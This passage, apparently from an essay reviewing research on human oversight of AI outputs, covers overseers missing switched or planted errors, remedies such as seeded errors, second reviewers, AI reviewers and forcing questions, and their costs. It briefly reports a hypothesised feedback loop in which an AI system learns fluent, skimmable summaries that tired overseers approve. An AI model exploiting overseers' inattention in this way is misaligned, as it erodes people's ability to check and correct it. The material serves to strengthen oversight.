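Another of Wu's experiments suggests that people can lose track of their own decisions even without distraction. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and 39 of them never reported it. The switch came after they had chosen, so the result doesn't show that they chose carelessly. It does suggest that an overseer who reads in a log that she approved a change may accept this without remembering whether she did.

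Approvals can also become training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve fluent explanations and developers count those approvals as successes. The system then learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer's checking worse. This is a position paper without an experiment, and the loop occurs only if developers train on approvals without checking them against anything else. If they do, an overseer's lapses would also affect what the system learns, much as a rater's do.

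### Remedies and what they cost

Reviewing one output at a time, with nothing else going on, has the best laboratory support. It removes the second task and most of the loss in performance from switching. A rater can turn off a podcast without delaying any work, but a developer with several agents has to leave some of them waiting. Few teams will accept that delay for every change, but most could accept it for changes to payments, passwords or stored data.

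Indirect evidence supports making separate passes for separate kinds of error, such as one for facts and another for tone. People find more errors when they know what to look for, and when they read a text more than once. But a second pass can nearly double the reading time, and some of the gain may come from the extra time alone. A fair test would compare two ten-minute passes with a single twenty-minute pass. Until someone runs that test, separate passes make the most sense for errors that a single reading rarely catches.

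Seeded errors are the best way to check whether reviewers are catching errors, but there is less evidence that they help reviewers catch more. In laboratory search tasks, planted targets with feedback mainly improved detection of similar targets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss seeded errors a break, a different task or retraining. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes basing part of raters' pay on how they answer questions with known answers.

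*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives an idea of how much rater screening a large preference dataset takes. The researchers made 9.4% of training tasks attention tests and dropped raters who failed two or more. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks.

A rule like that works only if the tests are easy. If a company instead planted realistic errors that a good rater catches 80% of the time, she would have a 62% chance of missing at least two of the first ten and being dismissed. Easy tests avoid this, but distracted raters can pass them, so realistic planted errors are better for comparing working conditions than for judging individuals. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to assess performance. In code,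 someone also has to make sure that every planted error is removed.

Adding an independent second reviewer roughly doubles labour costs, so it is worthwhile mainly where a missed error would be serious. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and should preferably have different expertise or look for different errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not be someone who benefits from the approval. A developer who wants to ship a feature today is therefore a poor choice to check the agent that wrote it.

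An AI reviewer costs less than a human one and isn't distracted by other tasks. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI checked AI-written summaries of company accounts for a single planted wrong figure. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the errors. It chose the line for the wrong figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. One lookup is a severe limit, so the result is little guide to how AI reviewers would perform with more. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the output, which would make it less useful as a second check, just as shared blind spots make a second human reviewer less useful.

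Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking overseers for their reasons before they approve something important, with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A related proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. The idea is plausible because a person who has to answer can't approve by reflex, but experiments on similar methods have had mixed results.

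Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people judge five AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The first group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but its advantage was reliable only over the second group, not over the group that got no questions.

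The researchers' adjusted analysis reverses the four groups' accuracy ranking, putting the assumptions group last. It also reverses their finding that people judged flawed drafts less accurately than sound ones, possibly because the two analyses coded right and wrong answers in opposite ways. If so, the adjusted figures would suggest that asking about assumptions improves accuracy, even compared with asking nothing. Otherwise, the questions may have made people less accurate.

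Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. It could still be worth doing where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Written reasons are also poor proof that someone paid attention. When Wu's participants justified an answer they had not chosen, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. Having to type in a correction discouraged Beck's participants from rejecting wrong figures, so requiring reasons only for approvals should lead reviewers to reject more wrong outputs, but also more correct ones.

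It might be better to ask reviewers of an agent's command a question they can answer only by reading it, such as which folder it will delete. Typing the folder's name takes a few seconds. If every prompt required this, people would soon copy the name without thinking, so this check is best kept for irreversible actions.
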